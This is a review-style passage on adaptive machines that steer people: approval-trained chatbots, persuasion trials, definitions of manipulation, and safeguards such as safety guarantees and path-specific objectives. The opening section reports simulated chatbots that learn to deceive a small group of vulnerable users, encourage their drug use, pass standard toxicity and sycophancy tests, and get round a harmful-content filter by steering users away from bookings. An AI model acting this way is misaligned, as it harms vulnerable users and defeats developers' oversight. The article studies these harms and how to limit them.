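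A chatbot can win more approval by giving different users different answers. Suppose 98 out of 100 users approve only of a responsible answer and the other two approve only of a harmful one. A chatbot that gives everyone the responsible answer gets 98 thumbs-up, while one that can tell the two groups apart and answers each accordingly gets 100. The second chatbot has learned a policy that depends on the person, which also made steering possible in the bar game. It learned to single out vulnerable people through ordinary personalisation, without instructions to look for them.

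In the main version, the background descriptions portrayed the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made the groups fairly easy to tell apart. Williams and colleagues report that the result held without this cue.

Such behaviour could be hard for a developer to detect. After training with 2% vulnerable users, the chatbot scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). In the booking setting, the team tried using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot then stopped lying about the booking but learned to steer users away from making one.

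The simulations show that training on approval can produce a chatbot that works against some users' interests, even though no one set that as its goal. They don't measure how often this happens in deployed products, because the researchers chose situations in which users might approve of responses that were against their interests, and programmed how the simulated users would react. The researchers call the setting with advice on harmful actions unrealistic, because simulated users who took the harmful option had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly.

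Most of the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Training over as many as ten was unstable and didn't produce significantly more harmful behaviour. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about chatbots that build relationships with people over months. Williams and colleagues point to a study by Wen and colleagues that did include real people, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters about whether answers were correct. That study comes closer to real feedback, but its raters were evaluating answers as a task, so it doesn't measure harm to ordinary users.

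For recommenders, the link between training and harm is also partly inferred. Carroll and colleagues say clickbait fits their theory's predictions. But editors wrote sensational headlines long before recommenders existed, so clickbait alone doesn't show that an algorithm learned to change its audience.

### Do language models learn from a partner?

Three studies from 2026 tested a narrower kind of adaptation, in which a language model has to improve through repeated play. People generally improved more reliably than the models did.

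Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026), in *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, used a simplified version of the card game The Mind. Two players each hold cards numbered between 1 and 100 and must play all of them in ascending order without communicating. There are no turns, so the only clue is how long the other player waits. If the last card was 20 and your lowest card is 60, a long silence suggests that your partner doesn't have a 25.

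The team tested 150 people and a range of models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with programs as their partners. Some partners used what the study calls a linear strategy, waiting a fixed time for each step between cards. Others used a Bayesian strategy, treating silence as evidence about the player's cards. In some games the partner also adjusted its speed to the player, so both could adapt.

The best models succeeded as often as people or more often, but they improved less consistently during the game. People were the only group whose success rate rose with every type of partner. The researchers also counted how often a player played a card too early in the first and last thirds of their cards, using the partners that adjusted their speed:

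| Player | Type of partner | Early error rate | Late error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Linear | 18.8% | 12.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Linear | 9.5% | 9.4% |
| People | Bayesian | 14.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Bayesian | 10.0% | 7.2% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that GPT-6 Astra adapted only to a limited extent. This is clear for the linear partner, but with the Bayesian partner the model's error rate fell by 28%, compared with 27% for people. The model also made fewer errors from the start, which left it less room to improve, and it played ten games with each type of partner while people played 30. The evidence that it adapts less than people do is therefore weaker than the overall result suggests.

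### Groups that overreact

Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj found a clearer difference between LLMs and humans in a number-guessing game (*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, 2026). In each round, every member of a group submits a number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. Members can't communicate or see each other's guesses. After each round, they learn whether the total was too high or too low, and in some games by how much. Each group played ten games, with up to 15 rounds in each to find the target.

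The researchers compared groups of language models with human groups from a 2011 study. With each successive game of the same kind, human groups needed 0.91 fewer rounds when players learned only the direction of the error, and 0.57 fewer when they also learned its size. Most groups of models showed little change, and one model clearly got worse when it received the size of the error.

The models tended to overcorrect. If a group's total was 10 too high, the average human group would lower it by about 7.7, while the average group of models would lower it by about 13.9, leaving it 3.9 too low. Each model was trying to fix the error, and together they overshot. People were more likely to leave their number alone, and in larger groups some never changed it during a game, so the others had fewer changes to adjust to.

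All of the models in this comparison were well behind the best available in late 2026. Maini and colleagues also trained another model with reinforcement learning to keep its number more often, so training seems able to reduce the habit of changing it. The models played only with other models, and they might have overreacted less with steadier human partners.

### Remembering advice without using it

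A third study, *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026), compared four designs for agents that store lessons from earlier games with 32 people in three games. The games were Four in a Row, a small version of Othello, and one in which the player builds walls to trap a cat. Each game has tempting moves that turn out badly. In Othello, for example, beginners often flip as many discs as they can, which can leave them with few good moves later.

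People gradually stopped falling for these moves. In Four in a Row, all 12 participants in the final data came to play more like a program that calculates the best move. In Othello, 10 of 11 participants made better decisions in critical positions. The agents sometimes improved for a while but then slipped back, even though the researchers recorded 128 games for each agent and required each person to play only 11 games.

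The agents often wrote themselves sensible advice, such as checking for threats or cutting off the cat's shortest path, and then failed to follow it. Guo and colleagues left out programs trained by reinforcement learning on the games themselves, which can become far better than ordinary players. Their result therefore applies to agents that learn by keeping notes and doesn't cover systems that a developer retrains.

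These studies are evidence against the idea that a chatbot learns about someone during a conversation and gets steadily better at steering them. However, they measured coordination and strategy, and none gave a model a reason to influence a person. A company could also make a chatbot better at steering people without waiting for language models to become better learners. It could run a search like the one in Experiment 3 on the chatbot's instructions, trying two versions and keeping whichever produced more sales.

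### Persuasion without learning

A system can also change what people think or do without learning anything from them. Persuasion trials measure this ability. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

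On average across the first two experiments, the AI systems moved people's ratings 13.9 points further than a chat on a neutral topic did. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who could choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved ratings by 8.3 points.

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. After the coaching, the debaters wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims, but their effect rose only to 9.7 points, an increase that wasn't statistically significant. Although the debaters had a chance to learn from the AI, the researchers didn't retrain the AI on the results of its conversations, so its advantage can't have come from that.

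The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it could deliver. It wrote an average of 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Since the limit changed both length and speed, the experiment can't separate their effects. Speed here means writing speed, not the learning speed that decided who led in the bar game.

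Across the groups in the experiment, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the partner had made things up (r = 0.05). This supports the premise that people often can't notice what a machine is doing, at least when they would have to check dozens of claims in 15 minutes.

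### From opinions to money

In the fundraising experiment, the AI competed with 18 professional canvassers from a company that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence out of the £1 bonus. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

The trials measured effects on real people, and the donations involved real money. However, the researchers chose the goals, so the trials show how effectively an AI system can pursue a goal that an operator gives it. They provide no evidence about whether harmful goals emerge from training on clicks or approval. The participants had also agreed to take part in paid research, and people who would ignore such a conversation in everyday life might react differently.

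Most of the effect on opinions faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

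How often someone talks to the system may therefore matter more than any single conversation. A chatbot that someone uses every day could renew its influence before it faded, and its operator would also collect many more responses for training. None of these trials tested persuasive skill, repeated contact and retraining together.

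## Personal autonomy and limits on adaptive machines

In Experiment 3 of the bar game, participants chose every cursor position themselves, and they chose well given how the bar behaved. Chasnov and colleagues still describe the machine as "effectively controlling the human's actions", because it had arranged the consequences of each movement so that the best position for the participant was also the best for the machine.

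Employers routinely arrange consequences through wages, shops through prices and governments through fines, and few people think that a decent wage takes away a worker's freedom. If the steering in the bar game wronged anyone, it must be for some reason other than that it arranged consequences.

### Autonomy and hidden influence

Personal autonomy is the capacity to make one's own choices and act for one's own reasons. Philosophers often split it into two conditions, that the person can think a decision through and can endorse the reasons behind it on reflection. Everyone is subject to outside influence, and neither condition requires freedom from it.

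The participants met the first condition within each trial, since they could find the shortest bar. It is less clear whether they met the second. If asked why they ended up at the centre of the window, they could have said only that the bar was shortest there, not that a program had spent nearly seven minutes making it so.

Philosophers often view manipulation as hidden influence. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites a version in which the manipulator acts intentionally and covertly, "targeting and exploiting" weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. Experiment 3 may not meet that definition, because the machine relied on people being good at the task, and a careless participant would have been harder to steer. The program that Dezfouli and colleagues trained to provoke mistakes fits better, since it used lapses in attention. Both cases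 count as manipulation if hidden influence is enough by itself.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues focus mainly on manipulation that no designer intended. They compare possible definitions of manipulation by four features, starting with incentives. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training.

Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. A machine has an incentive to influence a person if a path runs from the machine's action, through the person's behaviour, to the machine's reward. In the bar game, the machine's slope affects its cost both directly and through the cursor, and the second path gives the machine an incentive to influence the person. A system might not act on such an incentive. For example, the machine in Experiment 1 had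 the same cost function, but its learning rule did not account for the person's reaction.

Intent is meant to separate accidents from systematic behaviour. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends an influence if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that influence affects some objective. This doesn't imply that the system is conscious, or that its designers are no longer responsible for it. One possible test is to change how the system's actions affect people and see whether it adapts to keep its influence. The machine in Experiment 3 does well on this test, because it still brought people to its optimum when the researchers changed both cost functions.

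The adversaries that Dezfouli and colleagues trained would do badly on the test during a game, because they had stopped learning by then, but their training would pass it. A regulator who examined only the finished system could therefore miss planning that took place earlier.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who knows about an influence and agrees to it has been persuaded, while someone who knows and doesn't agree has been coerced. It's hard to say how much a person must know to count as aware. They might not know that a system exists, how it makes decisions, or how its developers trained it. Asking people whether they noticed an influence is also unreliable, because the question may prompt them to say they did.

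The last feature is harm, which usually means that the person is worse off than they would otherwise have been. Judging this requires a comparison with some alternative. For a recommender system, the alternative could be random posts, posts in date order, a competitor's recommendations, or no service.

Leaving any of these features out of the definition causes problems. If the definition did not require harm, a program that chooses maths exercises to improve students' knowledge would count as manipulative. If it did not require intent, a random action that happened to mislead someone could also count. Carroll and colleagues do not settle on a single definition.

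### Four cases

Four cases help to show which features matter. In each, someone arranges consequences that change what another person does.

| Case | Is the purpose hidden? | Is the person worse off? |
|---|---|---|
| Bar game, Experiment 3 | Yes | Worse off than with a machine that copies them, better off than at the Nash point |
| Exoskeleton that lowers effort unnoticed | No, only the method | No, unless they need the exercise |
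| Agent trained to produce fair splits | Yes | Depends how much they send |
| Openly posted price | No | Not in their own view when they buy |

The posted price is most like the bar game. A price is a policy because it sets how much a customer pays as a function of how much they buy. A discount on the second item makes moving in one direction more attractive, much as the slope of 5/11 did. But the customer can read the price, guess why the shop chose it, and go elsewhere. If the shop secretly used browsing history to set a different price for each customer, customers could still read the price but would probably be wrong about the reason.

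People who wear the exoskeleton may not know how it adjusts its push, but they know what it is for, because they put it on to save effort. Drivers are in the same position with power steering. The case would change if the maker also trained the device to make wearers dependent on it so that they kept paying a subscription.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained an agent to equalise earnings between itself and a human player. Many people would approve of that goal, but the players were not told about it. Equalising earnings can also leave a player worse off. Someone who sends 6 of their 20 units and gets 2 back ends with 16, the same as the agent, but would have had 20 by sending nothing.

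These cases suggest that a hidden purpose matters more than a hidden method. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them. By that definition, Experiment 3 and the fairness agent are manipulative, while the exoskeleton and the posted price are not.

### Does a benefit excuse hidden control?

Someone who thinks only welfare matters would judge each case by how well off it leaves people. On this view, nothing is wrong with the exoskeleton, and steering in the bar game is an improvement if the alternative is the Nash point. Hidden influence deserves suspicion because it often leads to bad results, but it isn't bad in itself. Making donation the default on an organ donation form greatly increases registrations, partly because people tend not to change defaults. A defender of this default can point out that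 any form must have one, and that it saves lives.

A critic can reply that welfare can't show whether steering is acceptable until someone has chosen how to measure it and what to compare it with. In the bar game, whether steering looks beneficial depends on which other machine it is compared with. If the machine can change what the person wants, as in the story of Bob, even a perfect measure of satisfaction may not help. The people who run the machine will usually make these choices, and the person affected can't dispute them if the influence is hidden.

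Others believe that hidden control wrongs people even when they benefit. Suppose a daughter worries that her father is lonely and secretly asks his neighbours to invite him on walks. He gets fitter and enjoys himself. If he finds out, he may still be upset, because he thought the neighbours wanted his company. He has been making decisions about his friendships based on a false belief. A machine that steers someone towards a healthier diet without telling them could wrong them in the same way.

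Influencing people in ways they don't understand arguably doesn't wrong them in itself. People rarely understand what influences them, and if that were enough to wrong them, most of the devices they own would be objectionable too. People can also agree to hidden influence in advance, for example by asking a recommender system to get them interested in maths without announcing each attempt.

Someone who objects to hidden control can accept both points and object only to control for a purpose that the person being controlled would not have expected or agreed to. This narrower position seems stronger, and it explains why the father might object while the exoskeleton's wearer would not. Welfare still matters, because an openly harmful machine may be much worse than a secretly helpful one.

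Chasnov and colleagues conclude that algorithms whose goals differ from people's may need limits, but they don't say which ones. Researchers have proposed several, and each works at a different point in the process.

### Giving the machine the person's goal

The most direct approach is to replace the machine's cost function with the person's. In the bar game, this moves the outcome to the person's ideal point, and Isa and colleagues' algorithm can find that point without being given the formula. Chasnov and colleagues suggest that exoskeleton designers can similarly choose a cost function for the machine that reflects the wearer's energy use.

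A company with its own interests might accept a compromise in which its machine minimises the sum of the two costs. In the bar game, that sum is lowest at about (0.075, 0.268). The person's cost there is 0.040, half of what it is with a machine that copies them, and the machine's cost is 0.021, almost the same as before. The machine could hold a person at this point by using a policy with a slope of about 0.61. So even a company that cares about its own results could sometimes treat people much better with little change in its own costs.

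The compromise depends on the scale of each cost, which the person's behaviour doesn't reveal. So someone has to decide how much a unit of the person's cost is worth compared with a unit of the machine's.

Outside the laboratory, designers also have to decide which of a person's changing preferences to serve. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people about their meta-preferences, meaning what they would like to want or do. A social network could ask users how much time they hope to spend on it next month and take the answer into account. That gives users some say in how the system influences them, but a company that earns money from their time has a reason not to ask, or to ignore the answer.

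### Restricting what the machine can adapt

Another option is to let the machine adjust its actions but not its policy. The gradient learner in Experiment 1 did this, and typical outcomes ranged from the Nash point to the human-led Stackelberg point.

The machine's ideal point, (0, 0), lies exactly halfway between those two outcomes, so a machine that learned at the right speed could bring people there despite what looks like a strong protection. Suppose a person moves the cursor slightly, waits, and keeps the change if the bar has become shorter. If the machine completes 5/11 of its response before the person judges the result, the person will settle at the centre of the window, just as they do with a slope of 5/11. For someone who waits half a second, the right learning rate is about 0.02, between two of the rates the experiment tested.

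The learning rule would still not account for the person's reaction, but an engineer who tried several rates and kept the one that gave the machine the lowest cost would be steering people through that choice. Carroll and colleagues raise a similar concern about recommender systems. Even if a system optimises only short-term results, its developers may repeatedly retrain and adjust it in ways that favour long-term influence on users. A restriction would have to cover how developers tune and retrain the system, as well as the program itself.

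Restricting the machine can also make people worse off. Compared with the steering policy, an action-level learner leaves the person with a higher cost if it learns slowly and a lower cost if it learns quickly. The restriction does not specify the learning speed, so it does not ensure that the person benefits.

### A guarantee against specified harm

Instead of restricting how a machine learns, designers can require evidence that each change is unlikely to cause a particular harm. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, propose algorithms that satisfy

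Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here D is the data, a(D) is the solution the algorithm produces from it, and g measures undesirable behaviour, where values above zero are unacceptable. δ is the permitted probability of failure. If δ is 0.05, the algorithm must have at least a 95% chance of producing an acceptable solution.

The algorithm divides its data in two. It uses the first part to find a promising solution, then runs a statistical test on the second part to check whether the solution is safe. If the test can't provide enough confidence, the algorithm reports that it has found no solution.

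Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on a program that calculates insulin doses for people with type 1 diabetes, using a detailed simulation of the body. They defined harm as an increase in low blood sugar, which can cause confusion, coma or death. A standard learning algorithm often proposed changes that increased low blood sugar, even though its reward penalized it. The new algorithm never proposed such a change in 200 simulated trials, and it could safely improve the treatment after one to five months of data.

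The guarantee covers only the harm that someone has defined, so whether the steering machine in the bar game counts as safe depends on the baseline used for the person's cost. If harm means raising that cost above its level at the Nash point, the machine passes easily. If harm means raising it above 0.08, the level when the machine copies the person, the machine fails as soon as it lowers its slope below 1.

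Thomas and colleagues want the "user" to define the measure, by which they mean whoever applies the learning algorithm. In a clinic, the user could be a doctor acting for a patient. For a chatbot, it would be the company that trains it, not the person talking to it. They also acknowledge that their method can't prevent harms the user never considered.

Averages can hide harm too. If an update improves life by one point for 98 people and worsens it by 20 points for the other two, the average still rises. Developers who relied on that average would approve a chatbot like the one that learned to encourage drug use in a small group of simulated users. They could add a separate limit for vulnerable people, but they would first have to identify them.

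Repeated updates add to the risk. If a company retrained its system every week and each update had an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be about 93%. A smaller δ would reduce this risk but require more data. People may also respond to a new policy in ways that data from the old one don't predict. A person may try to work out what a chatbot is doing, which a simulated body doesn't do with the insulin calculator.

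### Removing the incentive to influence

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) consider things like political beliefs, where it's hard to say what result would be good. They call such things "delicate" if they are hard to write a reward for and easy to influence in harmful ways. They train a machine so that it gains nothing by changing people's beliefs, rather than telling it which beliefs to encourage.

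Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A shorter one would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The researchers instead have the agent calculate its reward as if the person would stay on the path whatever the agent did. Pushing the person then has no value, so the agent goes the long way round. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, because it still responds to where the person actually is.

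The same method can stop the machine in Experiment 3 from steering the person. If the machine evaluates each slope as if the cursor would stay at 0.2, its best policy is to keep copying the person, as it would be with a participant who refused to move. The machine no longer gains anything by making the centre of the window more attractive.

A machine can still influence people after its incentive to do so is removed. For example, a machine that copies the cursor affects where people go. The slow learner in Experiment 1 also took no account of people's reactions, yet it left them at their worst outcome.

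Farquhar and colleagues found a related problem when they simulated a recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Treating preferences as delicate slowed the change in what users liked, had little effect on accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations changed them, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. The method makes a system safe only if its unintended influence is also harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability and say it is hard to prove.

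The machine also needs an estimate of what the person would have done if the machine had followed some default behaviour. Experiments alone can't provide this estimate over several steps, so developers need a simulation or further assumptions. They must also choose the default, which is again a decision about what to compare the machine with.

### Telling people about the machine

A company could tell people that they are dealing with a machine, that it learns from them, what it is trying to achieve, or what rule it is following, and these disclosures can have different effects. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, people who knew they were playing a program gave in to extortion when the game was long enough. In Treiman and colleagues' experiment, people who knew their answers would train a machine rejected more unfair offers. Telling people that a machine is present may therefore make them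 more compliant, while telling them that it is learning may lead them to resist.

In the bar game, disclosure would give participants a reason to resist only if it included how the slope was changing between trials and whom the changes favoured. Even then, they could only make the search fail or leave the experiment. Disclosure is more useful when people can also change the machine's goal or choose another service.

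Companies can also disclose facts selectively. A notice saying "this system adapts to you" could be accurate but tell people almost nothing about what the system is adapting for. Mirsky and colleagues point out that an assistant can steer a decision by choosing which facts to present, even if they are all true. They also warn that human oversight fails when people lack the time, context or expertise to judge what they are approving.

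*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* studies a more specific kind of disclosure, an interface that alerts people to manipulation while they talk to a chatbot. It measures whether the alerts reduce the chatbot's effect on their beliefs. The approach depends on detecting manipulation, and a company that profits from it would have little reason to make its detector work well.

Openness doesn't solve every problem either. If a subscription takes one click to start and a long phone call to cancel, people who try to cancel know about the obstacle but still face it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts that covertness is a good rough guide to manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. If only hidden influence counted as manipulation, a company could avoid the charge by publishing an explanation that few people would read.

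### When nobody intended to manipulate

A law against manipulation must specify whether intent matters and, if so, whose. Carroll and colleagues report that market manipulation must be intentional to be illegal in the United States, but not in the United Kingdom. They also report that most American laws on deceptive trading don't require intent, although courts treat it as important evidence because it is hard to prove.

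Learning machines make this harder. In the bar game, the designers chose the machine's cost function and programmed it to search for policies that reduced that cost, so it would be hard to call the steering accidental. The chatbot's developers, however, trained it to gain users' approval, and it learned to do so with a few simulated users by encouraging their drug use.

*Strengthening the EU AI Act*, published before lawmakers had settled the act's final text, discusses a ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques. If the word refers to the company's intent, the ban might not cover a system that learned to steer people without anyone intending it. The paper favours a definition like Carroll and colleagues', which is based on whether the system's behaviour shows planning towards an objective. That definition could cover the chatbot, provided a regulator could show a systematic pattern rather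 than a few bad answers.

The second reading seems better suited to learning machines, because otherwise a company could protect itself by not finding out what its training had produced. It would still leave difficult cases. A recommender system might change people's tastes as a side effect of showing them what they already like, even if its training doesn't reward the change. Under a test based on planning, this might not count as manipulation, even if it did more damage than the chatbot.

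Regulators would also need evidence, but Carroll and colleagues note that outside researchers rarely get access to commercial systems, and that studying them without permission usually breaches the terms of use. Researchers can use fake accounts to record what a system shows, but they can't measure how it changes beliefs this way because the users aren't real.

Courts often ask how a reasonable person would understand a message, but this test makes less sense for personalised advertising that a system has written for one individual at a particular moment. A company may generate so many versions that it can't monitor them all or recover them later. Without records of what each person saw, it may be unable to establish whether its system manipulated anyone.
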